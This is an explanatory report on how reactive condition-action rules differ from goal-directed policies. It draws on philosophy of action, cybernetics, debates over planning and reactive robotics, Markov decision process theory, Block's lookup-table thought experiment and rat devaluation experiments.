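# Reactive rules and policies: responding to situations and committing to goals

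## What is a reactive rule, and what is a policy?

A reactive rule is an instruction or disposition of the form "in situation C, do A", which an agent applies without considering what A will bring about. People act on a reactive rule when they snatch a hand away from a hot pan. A policy is a standing commitment to an aim, or to a way of acting in future, that guides an agent's later choices and that the agent does not reconsider lightly. For example, someone saving for a house has a policy that affects many decisions they did not list when they started, such as whether to take a holiday, buy a car or change jobs.

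Several fields draw this distinction, usually under other names. Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions. Philosophers of action ask what an intention adds to a desire, and decision theorists disagree over whether a rational agent should choose act by act or settle on a general way of acting. Roboticists have to decide how much a machine should compute before it moves. A reactive rule and a policy can produce exactly the same behaviour for long stretches, which is a difficulty for all of these fields.

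### One glass of wine

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2005) described a person who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. One glass of wine adds to the pleasure, and a second would add more but undermine the work. When thinking about dinners in general, this person prefers one glass to two. During dinner, when a second glass is on offer, the preference briefly reverses, and the person would rather have two just this once.

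Suppose a diner prepares for being offered a second drink. She might train herself to follow a reactive rule: if offered a second drink, refuse. Or she might adopt a policy of keeping the evening clear for work. On an ordinary night, an observer couldn't tell which she had done, because either way she would refuse the drink and be at her desk an hour later.

If the waiter brings a strong cocktail instead, the rule yields no response because it covers only a second glass of wine, and she drinks or declines as the mood takes her. If she has the policy, she can consider how a cocktail would affect the next three hours and turn it down, even though she never thought of cocktails when she made the commitment. The rule can also require a refusal that the policy gives her no reason to make, such as when the second glass is alcohol-free wine, or when a message arrives during the main course to say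 that the work is no longer needed that night. A talkative friend who proposes coffee until midnight threatens her plans for the evening without offering any alcohol, and only the policy helps her notice this.

Bratman's own version of the commitment is narrower than "keep the evening clear". His diner resolves to have only one glass of wine at dinner, which Bratman calls "a general intention, a personal rule". Read literally, it covers cocktails no better than the reactive rule does. It is still a policy because the diner adopted it based on her ranking of whole patterns of dinners, can return to that ranking in an unusual case, and does not reconsider the question every time a bottle appears. A commitment to an aim covers more new situations than a commitment to a way of acting, but it also leaves more to work out at the table, which makes it easier for a tempted diner to persuade herself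 that one cocktail will do no harm.

A goal, or aim, is a state of affairs for the sake of which an agent acts, here an evening of productive work. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, sensibly restricts goals to situations that the agent values and believes will not, or may not, come about unless the agent intervenes. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, not merely wanting to. At the table she may want the second glass very much and still intend to refuse it. A model represents what would follow from each available act. Hers may amount to little more than the belief that cocktails send her to sleep by nine. When she uses it to pick an act because the act would lead to something she wants, she is doing means-end reasoning.

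Decision theorists make that last step exact by calculating each option's expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose she values the evening's work at 10 and the pleasure of the cocktail at 3, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cocktail will ruin the work. Refusing is worth 10 and accepting is worth 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so she should refuse. If the cocktail is weak and the chance of ruin is only 20 per cent, accepting is worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so she should accept. A reactive rule doesn't use probabilities, so revising this estimate wouldn't change its response.

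A decision tree is a diagram that shows such choices and chance events in the order they occur. Each point of choice is a node. Her tree has a node in the afternoon, where she either adopts the policy or doesn't, then a chance event (the waiter either offers a drink or doesn't), then another node at the table. Much of the philosophical argument about policies is over whether, at the table, she may reason as if she had made no choice in the afternoon.

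### Looking up a response and working one out

The artificial intelligence theorist Gary Drescher distinguished two kinds of machine, and the distinction closely fits the diner's case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought it to a wider audience, and explained it in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason interview about his book *Freedom Evolves*. A situation-action machine has a stock of rules, each pairing a situation with an act. Dennett compares it to a person who carries a list in a wallet and consults it when an important decision comes up. If the conditions for an entry hold, the person does what is written there without knowing why. A choice machine instead predicts the likely outcome of each act open to it, and selects among the acts according to how much it values or disvalues those outcomes.

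Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) imagines a computer-generated world containing an agent with tasty fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent derives what would be the case if it moved right (it gets the fruit) and if it moved left (it falls). Its preferences give the fruit positive utility and the fall negative utility, so it moves right. Drescher considers this computation to be choice, because the agent selects an act by the desirability of what would be the case if it took that act. The program fixes everything that happens in this world from the start, but he argues that the agent still chooses, just as it would still be adding if it summed a column of figures.

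The agent avoids the cliff because it has worked out that moving left would take it over the edge, even though it never moves left. Drescher conceded that he had no formal theory of this "would be-if" relation to present, and pointed to a sketch in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He needs such a theory chiefly for cases in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance. In the examples of fruit and cliffs, or wine and work, the ordinary understanding of what an act would cause is enough.

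Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the move from machines that only react to machines that predict as a change in the form of their rules. Minsky's *Levels of Mental Activities* starts with simple If-Do rules and lists their problems. Exceptions have to be written into the Ifs, and those exceptions have exceptions of their own. Several rules may also match the same situation, so the machine needs a way to choose between them, such as a fixed order of priority, the rule that worked most recently, or chance. For harder problems, Minsky turns to rules with a third part, which helps to predict the effects of each action. A rule that only pairs a situation with an action can do no more than trigger that action, but a machine that also stores what each action leads to can consider several before performing any of them. Its collection of rules then serves as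 a model.

Dennett regards both kinds as machines but considers the choice machine much freer, since it acts on its values and on what it knows. According to Reason magazine's review of his book *Freedom Evolves*, he classes amoebas, birds and most other animals as situation-action machines, but not people. That is a bold claim about what happens inside many species. Watching a bird take off when a cat approaches will not establish it, because a bird that looked ahead would take off too.

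The diner with the reactive rule is, as far as wine goes, a situation-action machine. The diner with the policy resembles a choice machine, but not exactly. With the second glass in front of her, she momentarily values drinking it above refusing. A choice machine that scored the options by its values at that moment would correctly foresee the pleasure and the lost evening, and drink. Metapsychology's review of Bratman's *Faces of Intention* describes the simplest model of action, on which her choice just reveals what she preferred at the time, in order to show what that model leaves unexplained. With a policy, she has already settled the matter, and it takes more than a passing change in her ranking to unsettle it. Foresight alone does not provide this constancy. In this one respect the policy resembles the reactive rule, which would also have kept her to one glass. An agent may therefore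 have either foresight or constancy without the other.

### What "policy" means

The word "policy" can be confusing because different literatures use it for nearly opposite things. In game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions, a player's strategy covers every contingency. The article *Strategy (Part I)* quotes the philosopher Don Ross's definition of a strategy as a predetermined "programme of play" that fixes the player's response to every possible strategy of the other players. Machine learning usually calls such a mapping from situations to acts a "policy", and the word doesn't imply commitment or even thought. The online essay *Selection vs Control*, which compares different kinds of optimising system, describes a thermostat's "policy" of correcting the temperature when its sensor reading is off. This report always uses *strategy* for a complete specification, fixed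 in advance, of what to do in every situation that may arise. The diner's strategy would be very long, with separate entries for wine, cocktails, alcohol-free wine, talkative friends and fire alarms.

Bratman's policies are far less complete. They are a kind of plan, and plans, which he calls "intentions writ large", are typically partial. For example, a person might decide in the morning to go to a concert that night, then work out during the day which concert to attend, how to get tickets and what to do until then. Elijah Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013) summarises Bratman's plans as stable controllers of conduct. Someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to reconsider it, and without reconsideration can be expected to carry it out. In the same summary, a policy is an open-ended plan to act in a certain way in cases that fit a certain description. The content of a policy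 can therefore have exactly the same if-then form as a reactive rule.

In politics and ordinary speech, "policy" tends to refer to a goal. A government with a policy of full employment has chosen a result and left its ministries to decide how to achieve it. Ordinary usage is not consistent, though. A shop's policy of "no refunds without a receipt" specifies an act and a condition but no goal.

This report uses "policy" in Bratman's sense, stated broadly enough to include commitments to an aim as well as to a way of acting. Policies and reactive rules can both take the form of a conditional, so grammar cannot distinguish them. In the shop, the same sentence on the laminated card expresses a policy for the manager and a reactive rule for the new assistant. The manager introduced the refund policy to prevent fraud, and can recognise a case in which it fails to serve that purpose (a regular customer,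 a faulty kettle still in its box, a till that was out of paper all morning) and decide whether to make an exception. The assistant has simply learned to say no when there is no receipt.

Wording does not separate the two either, because almost any instruction can be phrased as a conditional or as an aim. The diner can restate her aim as a conditional, "if a drink would spoil the evening's work, refuse it." This has the form of a reactive rule, but applying it still takes means-end reasoning, because she has to estimate what the drink would do and cannot tell by looking at the glass. Conversely, an engineer could print "keep the evening clear" on a device that contained only a list of forbidden drinks, and the device would be as reactive as before. The distinction depends on what happens between meeting the situation and acting in it, and on whether the instruction is something the agent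 has settled on and could revise for good reason.

### From reflexes to planning programs

Long before these terms existed, Descartes held that a machine would need a separate arrangement of its organs for each action, whereas reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in all sorts of situations. He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to get through life as people do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the passage in *What Computers Can't Do*, his critique of artificial intelligence, and credits Descartes with being the first to see the limits of such a machine.

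Physiologists called the piecemeal response a reflex, and in the early twentieth century psychologists of the stimulus-response school tried to explain all behaviour in terms of reflexes. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and the response that preceded the reward, but is not itself part of what the animal learns. On this account, a cat that has learned to get out of a box by pressing a latch has acquired a tendency to press in that setting, and it need not expect anything from pressing. Such tendencies are reactive rules in the strict sense, acquired by experience. For some decades, many psychologists thought talk of purpose unscientific.

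Engineers helped make purpose respectable again. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but as Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and a goal. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

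In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object, living or not, through its output and the relation of that output to its input, ignoring its internal organisation. They first divided behaviour into active, which draws its energy from the object itself, and passive, which does not, such as the flight of a thrown stone. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because there is no final condition towards which its movement tends.

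Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they turned to feedback for something more precise. In negative feedback, the margin of error between the object's present position and the goal controls what the object does next, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. They also classed some behaviour as purposeful without feedback, where no signal arrives once the movement has begun. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike. If feedback is continuous but poorly damped, the object swings back and forth past its target, overshooting by more each time. They noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

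The final division is between feedback that predicts and feedback that does not. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They reserved the word "teleology" for purpose controlled by feedback. This removed the idea that had discredited the word, a cause that comes later than its effect, since the error that steers the torpedo exists at the moment of steering.

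Within a few years, the philosopher Richard Taylor observed in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the paper's suggestions had taken on a significance not wholly apparent when it came out. But the paper does not distinguish reactive rules from policies. Two reactive rules would be enough to steer a simple torpedo: it turns left if the signal is stronger on the left, and right if the signal is stronger on the right. The torpedo need not represent the courses it does not take. Even the cat's prediction is about the mouse, whereas the agent between the fruit and the cliff predicts the results of its own alternative acts. *Selection vs Control* draws the same distinction using later machines. A heat-seeking missile follows one path and corrects it using its sensors, and even if it carries a simple model of the target's position, it probably steers by formula. A chess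 program examines many moves and evaluates each before playing one.

According to Minsky, the first machine that clearly showed aim, persistence and resourcefulness was the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program by Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon. In *Intentions and Goals*, he describes how the program, at each step, compares a description of the present situation with a description of the wanted one, lists the differences and applies some technique to the most serious one. The description of the wanted situation is new, and Minsky's *Difference-Engines* requires it of any machine of this type. A torpedo does not need one.

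Newell also championed the opposite design, production systems, which consist of condition-action rules. The logician Emil Post had invented them in the 1930s, and Newell proposed them as a model of human intelligence. Robert Kowalski's chapter *The Louse and the Mars Explorer* describes the cycle they run on: observe the world, find the rules whose conditions all currently hold, take their actions as candidates, choose among the candidates, act, and repeat. Whether such a system looks ahead depends entirely on how it chooses among the candidates.

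By the 1980s the two designs had become rival schools in robotics. Planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the current situation to a described goal, and did not act until they had found one. By then the situation had often changed. Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others built robots that had no central plan and connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. *Two Approaches to Agent Control*, a 1998 lecture slide from the University of Washington, describes reactive control as a set of situation-action rules, such as running forward if there is a dog behind and eating if there is food nearby. It describes planning as reasoning about the effects of combinations of actions, which lets the agent avoid "painting oneself into a corner". A robot with only the rule about the dog would run at once, even if there were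 a dead end ahead.

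## If both can be written as a table of responses, what difference remains?

A designer can try to give a robot both the speed of reacting and the foresight of planning by doing the planning beforehand. She works out the best action for every situation the robot could meet and stores the answers in a table, so the robot only has to look up its situation. Each row is a reactive rule. But the designer chose every row to serve a goal, and a robot that pursued the same goal by planning at each step could make the same movements.

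### Compiling an aim into a table

Suppose an agent can take a prize of 1 now, which ends the task, or advance and collect a prize of 2 at the next step. It discounts later prizes by a factor of 0.9 per step, so advancing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 now. Since 1.8 is more than 1, the table has the entry "advance" for the starting point and "collect" for the next one. The designer used the sizes of the prizes, the discount factor and the comparison to make the table, but the table contains none of them.

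If the later prize falls to 1, advancing is worth only 0.9. An agent that still has a model of the problem and learns of the fall will take the 1 now, while an agent that has only the table will still advance. Advancing is the better choice whenever the later prize is above 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, so an observer could watch both agents while the prize varied between 1.2 and 50 and see no difference.

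The same method works for larger problems. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually describe a problem as a Markov decision process. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, list its standard ingredients: a set of states, a set of acts, the chance of each next state after each act, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a starting state. The value V(s) of a state s is the most that an agent can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards discounted. It satisfies the equation

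V(s) = max over acts a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)].

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for act a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the act leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. Anyone who has the values can fill in the table by listing, for each state, an act that attains the maximum. In the example, the value of the second point is 2, and the value of the starting point is the larger of 1 and 0.9 × 2.

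### When a memoryless table is enough

According to a standard theorem, every finite, fully observed Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1 has a fixed, memoryless table whose expected total discounted reward is at least as high as that of any other strategy. This includes strategies that use the whole history and strategies that choose actions at random.

The proof starts with an arbitrary guess at the values. Putting the guess into the right-hand side of the equation produces a new guess, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two rounds cut the error to less than a tenth of the original. The guesses converge to a single set of values that no strategy can exceed, and a table that chooses a maximizing action in every state achieves them.

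"Markov" means that the chances of the next state, and the reward, depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. If a door opens only for someone who picked up a key an hour ago, the state must include whether the agent has the key, as well as where it is. Full observation means that the agent can always tell which state it is in.

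Having finitely many acts to choose from ensures that there is a best one to write in the table. If an agent could choose any positive whole number k and receive a reward of 1 − 1/k, a larger number would always be better, so no table could be optimal. Discounting keeps the total reward finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, and a reward of 2 is worth 20. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer the larger reward.

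The problem must also stay the same over time. A football team that is a goal behind may send its goalkeeper forward in the last minute but not in the tenth, so each situation in a table for football must include the time left. The rewards and chances must not change either, and the fall in the later prize broke this condition. The theorem guarantees a table only for the problem as it stood when the designer solved it.

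Full observation is lost as soon as two situations that need different responses look the same. Suppose a driver has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, the two junctions look exactly alike, and one wrong turn ends the trip. A memoryless table has a single row for "at a junction", so any fixed response is wrong at one of the two and the trip always fails. A driver who chooses at random at each junction, turning left with probability p, succeeds with probability p × (1 − p). The highest this can be is one quarter, when p is one half.

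One bit of memory solves the problem. The bit starts at 0. At each junction, the driver turns left and sets the bit to 1 if it is 0, and turns right if it is already 1. She now arrives every time. (The absent-minded driver in a decision theory puzzle is on a similar road but cannot keep such a bit.) The memory splits one row of the table into two, "junction, no turn made yet" and "junction, one turn made". It does not give the driver an aim, because both rows are still reactive rules that she could follow without knowing where the road leads.

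Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, describe a searcher that plans but fails because it has no memory. It looks for a missing person on a small grid with obstacles and can see only along its own row and column. Until it finds the person, it keeps going to the farthest reachable point in view. From one corner of a three-by-three grid, it goes to the next corner. In one arrangement of the obstacles, the farthest point from there is the corner it has just left, so it moves between the two corners forever. A planner correctly works out the steps to each destination, but a memoryless rule picks the destinations. The searcher does means-end reasoning about how to reach each corner, but not about whether going there will help find the person.

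### Every table maximises something

It is as easy to construct an "aim" from any table as to produce a table from an aim. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent always acts as the table prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the table is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility.

A diner with a rule against second glasses of wine can be described as maximising something, and so can a thermostat or a man who walks into every lamp-post on his street. If every possible pattern of behaviour fits this description, we learn nothing about an agent by applying it, so we cannot use it to distinguish agents with aims from agents without them.

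The construction is also useless for prediction, because writing down the utility function requires the whole table. With a genuine aim, we can infer the responses from the aim. Someone who knows how much the diner values her evening's work, and how she rates the risks to it, can predict how she will respond to the friend who suggests coffee until midnight, even if nobody has seen her in that situation.

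One remedy is to allow only utility functions that are discounted sums of rewards, where each reward can depend only on the current state and act. Abel and colleagues call such a reward function Markov. They focus on these functions because they match the usual idea of reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and because rewards that depend on the whole history become very hard to learn from as the history grows.

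The restriction does not rule out any single table. A designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent takes the act in the table and 0 when it takes any other. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the table gives a total reward of 10, and any departure that could occur lowers the expected total. The only exception is trivial. In an example from Abel and colleagues, two tables differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other.

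A Markov reward cannot specify every set of acceptable tables. An example from the same paper has two states and two acts, a and b, and a table is acceptable if it uses each act in exactly one state. The acceptable tables are therefore a in the first state and b in the second, or the reverse. No Markov reward can make only these two tables optimal. If both are optimal, then a and b are equally good in each state, so using a in both states or b in both states is optimal too.

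A family that wants supper at the same hour every day, but doesn't mind whether that hour is six or seven, has a wish of this kind. A reward for eating at six on Tuesday cannot depend on when the family ate on Monday unless Tuesday's state includes Monday's supper time. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. They prove that rewards also fail to express some tasks defined as rankings of tables or of trajectories, the sequences of states and acts an agent goes through.

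These failures also appeared when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable tables, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three acts. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express every set, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable tables became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. Some tasks that had no suitable reward acquire one if the acceptable tables need only be better than the others, and not all equally good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the 2021 proof supplies a counterexample for each type of task, but doesn't state general conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a suitable reward to exist. However, Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a given task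 and finite environment, or shows that none exists.

A stricter requirement is that one reward function should account for an agent's behaviour in several environments. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, which suggests that this requirement is a better test than whether an agent maximises something. In the two-step problem, the discounted value of the prize explains why the agent with a model advances when the later prize is 2 and stops when it is 1. To explain the agent with the table in the same way, one has to add a reward for advancing. This reward must be worth at least 0.1 to account for advancing towards a prize of 1, and at least 1 to account for advancing towards nothing. One can always add such a bonus, but it only restates the agent's rule as an aim.

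### How large does the table get?

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a practical way to compile goals into tables of responses. Until then, according to Schoppers, engineers had produced reactive behaviour in robots only by programming it by hand. His planner took a goal, without any particular starting point, and worked out suitable reactions for the situations it anticipated. The result, which he called a universal plan, replaced every ordinary plan that leads to the goal, and the environment's behaviour determined which part of it the robot carried out.

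In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg objected to the size of these plans. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to acts the agent can carry out immediately. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors has 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings. Ten sensors give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million, and 300 give more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

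A small electronic circuit might compute the same responses without storing every row of the table, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tables. The number of circuits that can be made from g simple components, called gates, grows much more slowly as g increases, so g must be on the order of 2ⁿ to have enough circuits for all the tables. Most tables therefore have no small circuit, though some do. Accepting approximately correct acts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the count is already this large when the only choice is whether to act.

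Ginsberg's examples show how much the table has to cover. A robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" faces more than 9! (362,880) situations. In another example, from Schoppers, a baby keeps moving the blocks. After the second or third interruption, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and might also consider whose baby it is. Ginsberg saw no reason to think a compact table could contain such responses. He did not object to preparing for likely contingencies, and he thought approximate tables were suitable for tasks such as walking. For harder tasks, he wanted a robot that could improve its performance by thinking for longer, which is impossible for a robot that only looks up its next act.

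The robotics researcher Nils Nilsson had suggested a compromise in which some table entries would be "plan". Ginsberg accepted that this would work but thought it turned the table into a store for plans the agent already had. When the entry is "plan", the agent needs a model to work out what to do, because the entry does not name an act it can simply carry out.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument would also make vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image would need an exponentially large circuit too. The argument concerned arbitrary functions, but the tasks that agents face have structure. Many combinations of readings never occur, and many of the rest call for the same response. An agent can also keep a little memory, so it does not need a separate response to every complete set of readings.

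Chapman demonstrated this with a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks and so solves a general form of the fruitcake problem. Its central circuit has 152 gates. He ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and it acts correctly in all of them. The program works by moving a few markers around the scene, much as a person might keep a finger on one spot while looking at another. It keeps one marker on the block to copy next, places another on a block with the same letter, and moves a third to the top of whatever is piled on that second block. It puts that top block on the table and repeats this until the block it needs is clear. It never records what the other blocks are, because it only has to move them out of the way.

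Blockhead is limited evidence. Chapman wrote it in a day and called it trivial, and its visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem by giving his robot special sensors, including one that detected how much of the word "fruitcake" it had built. Chapman's markers are less open to that complaint because most of their operations would be useful for other tasks. But Blockhead has no model of what its actions do. If blocks jumped back as soon as it put them on the table, it would keep putting them down forever, whereas the person with the baby in Ginsberg's example would try something else.

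Schoppers also answered Ginsberg in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), where he described universal plans as a way of saving time by using more storage. A cache stores results so that a system need not work them out again. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an act for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly hold the results of earlier planning. A robot with a cache can use a stored response when it has one and plan when it does not, so it can store some responses without giving up the model.

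Neither side had proved how small a complete universal plan could be. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom later considered plans that are small, select each act quickly, and always reach the goal when it is reachable. Here "small" and "quickly" mean that storage and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that such plans do not exist for all planning problems unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of computational problem, collapses. Most theorists believe that these classes do not collapse into one another.

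Giving up either requirement makes the construction easy. With unlimited storage, a designer can write out the best act for every situation and arrange the entries so that the agent finds them quickly. With unlimited time, the agent needs only a small planner that, at every step, finds a shortest route to the goal and carries out the first act. This result does not contradict Chapman, because it rules out a method that works for every planning problem, and Blockhead solves only one kind. Jonsson and Backstrom also mention a related result by Bart Selman that covers even problems with blocks, but it concerns plans that always use the fewest moves, and Chapman did not claim that Blockhead always does so.

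A planner that starts again at every step has to look for a shortest plan. Jonsson and Backstrom show why with an abstract example, which can be restated with a lamp and a fan. The goal is to have the lamp on, and the fan is irrelevant. When the fan is on, a careless planner proposes to turn it off and then light the lamp. When the fan is off, it proposes to turn the fan on first. Either plan would light the lamp in two acts, but the agent carries out only the first act before planning again, so it switches the fan on and off forever and never lights the lamp. The agent has a goal and an accurate model, but it lacks the constancy of a policy.

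### A table that can hold a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set aside questions of size by imagining unlimited storage, and asked whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence. He was challenging the idea behind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first strengthened the behaviourist's position into the claim that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

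Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say, and recording the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. The machine looks up the whole conversation so far, so it does not fail as the driver without memory did at the junctions.

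Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation. He compared the machine to a person who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person can play. Block accepted that some machines built by people could be intelligent, such as one that could learn and solve problems for itself. He also allowed for Martians who behave as humans do but whose minds work quite differently. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking up replies that others composed, does not count as intelligence.

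Philosophers who judge minds by behaviour can reply that nobody could build the machine in the example. Suppose the judge makes thirty remarks in the hour and chooses each from only a thousand possible sentences. Even with a single reply to each remark, the tape needs about 10⁹⁰ entries, ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that conversed so well would have to produce its replies more compactly, and might well have to reason to do so. Good conversation is therefore strong evidence of intelligence in practice, but this does not answer Block's point of principle, which requires only that the machine be conceivable.

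The example applies to aims as well as intelligence. When the agent in the two-step problem advances towards the larger prize, its movement results from a comparison that its designer made. The aim was the designer's, and the table passes on its results as the tape passes on the programmers' jokes. Block makes a related point elsewhere, that the same bodily movements may be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what is going on in the person's mind. But a table does not always come from someone else. A person who works out her own responses in advance and writes them down to save time has the same table as someone who copied it, but she also has the aim.

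### When the consequences change

A defender of tables can handle the fall in the prize by adding the size of the later prize to the table's situations. If the entry is "advance" above 1.11 and "take the 1" below it, an agent with only the table responds to the fall as the agent with a model does. But the prize at the starting point could also change, a toll could appear on the road, or the way ahead could become dangerous. A designer can provide for any one of these changes, but each independent yes-or-no feature she adds doubles the number of rows, which brings back Ginsberg's problem.

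A model can cover the same changes with much less storage, because it keeps the parts of the calculation separate. Suppose ten independent features each raise or lower the value of advancing by a fixed amount. A model needs only the ten amounts and a rule for adding them, while a complete table needs 1,024 rows. An eleventh feature adds one number to the model but doubles the table to 2,048 rows. A designer who notices the pattern may replace the rows with a circuit that does the addition. If the circuit also does the same addition for the alternative and chooses the act with the better total, it is a simple model, and the agent using it is no longer just looking up a response.

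Having a model does not guarantee the right response either. If nobody tells the agent that the later prize has fallen, it will advance, as the agent with the table does. If its model cannot represent tolls, it will ignore a toll. So an experimenter who changes an outcome to test whether an animal is pursuing it has to make sure the animal has learned of the change.

With Block's machine, by contrast, no remark within the hour would expose the difference, because the programmers have provided a reply to every one. The machine differs only in how it arrives at its replies. Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has the aims that best explain and predict its behaviour, would give that difference less weight than Block does. For agents of a realistic size, how they arrive at a response also affects what they can do next. When the later prize falls in value, a person who drew up her own list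 of responses can work out a new entry, but someone who copied the list from a stranger and never learned what it was for cannot.

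## How can an observer tell a response from the pursuit of an aim?

An observer who cannot see what produces an agent's acts can still change what those acts lead to. Suppose a rat in a box presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat may press because it wants a pellet and has learned that pressing brings one. Or it may press out of habit, following a reactive rule, because earlier pellets trained it to press whenever it is in the box. Either way, it presses at the same rate as long as pressing brings food it wants.

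Butterfill notes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that a purposive act normally happens only when it serves the agent's purpose. An experimenter can therefore remove the purpose and see whether the act stops.

### Spoiling the food and breaking the link

The devaluation test makes the outcome unwanted. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it has had enough, or makes it ill after it eats them, and then gives it the lever again. The contingency test leaves the food just as attractive but changes whether pressing the lever produces it. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing in both tests, while one that presses for the food will stop once it no longer wants the food or pressing no longer produces it.

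An experimenter can express the link between act and outcome as the chance of a pellet when the rat presses a lever minus the chance when it does not. If one press in five brings a pellet and no pellets arrive otherwise, the difference is 0.2. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that a moment without a press is just as likely to bring one, the difference falls to 0 and pressing earns the rat no extra food. A rat acting purely from habit should keep pressing, because pellets still follow one press in five and continue to strengthen the habit. The experimenter can also make each press cancel a pellet that was about to arrive, which is called an omission schedule. The difference is then negative, and a rat that wants food should stop pressing.

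The weakness of the contingency test is that the rat must experience the new arrangement at the lever and keeps learning as it does so. On an omission schedule, pressing never earns food, so even a habit would weaken for lack of reward.

The devaluation test avoids this problem because the rat learns to dislike the food away from the lever. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If pellets still arrived, a rat acting only from habit could press, taste a pellet that now disgusts it, and press less the next time. Its pressing would fall as a goal-directed rat's would, but because of the taste rather than any expectation about the food. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less from the start only if it combines two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now disgusting.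 Any rat will slowly give up a lever that yields nothing, so the experimenter needs a comparison group that is also tested without pellets but still likes the food.

### Rats that stop and rats that carry on

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in a second they strictly alternated within each session. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups therefore came to dislike a familiar food, and they differed only in whether pressing had produced that food.

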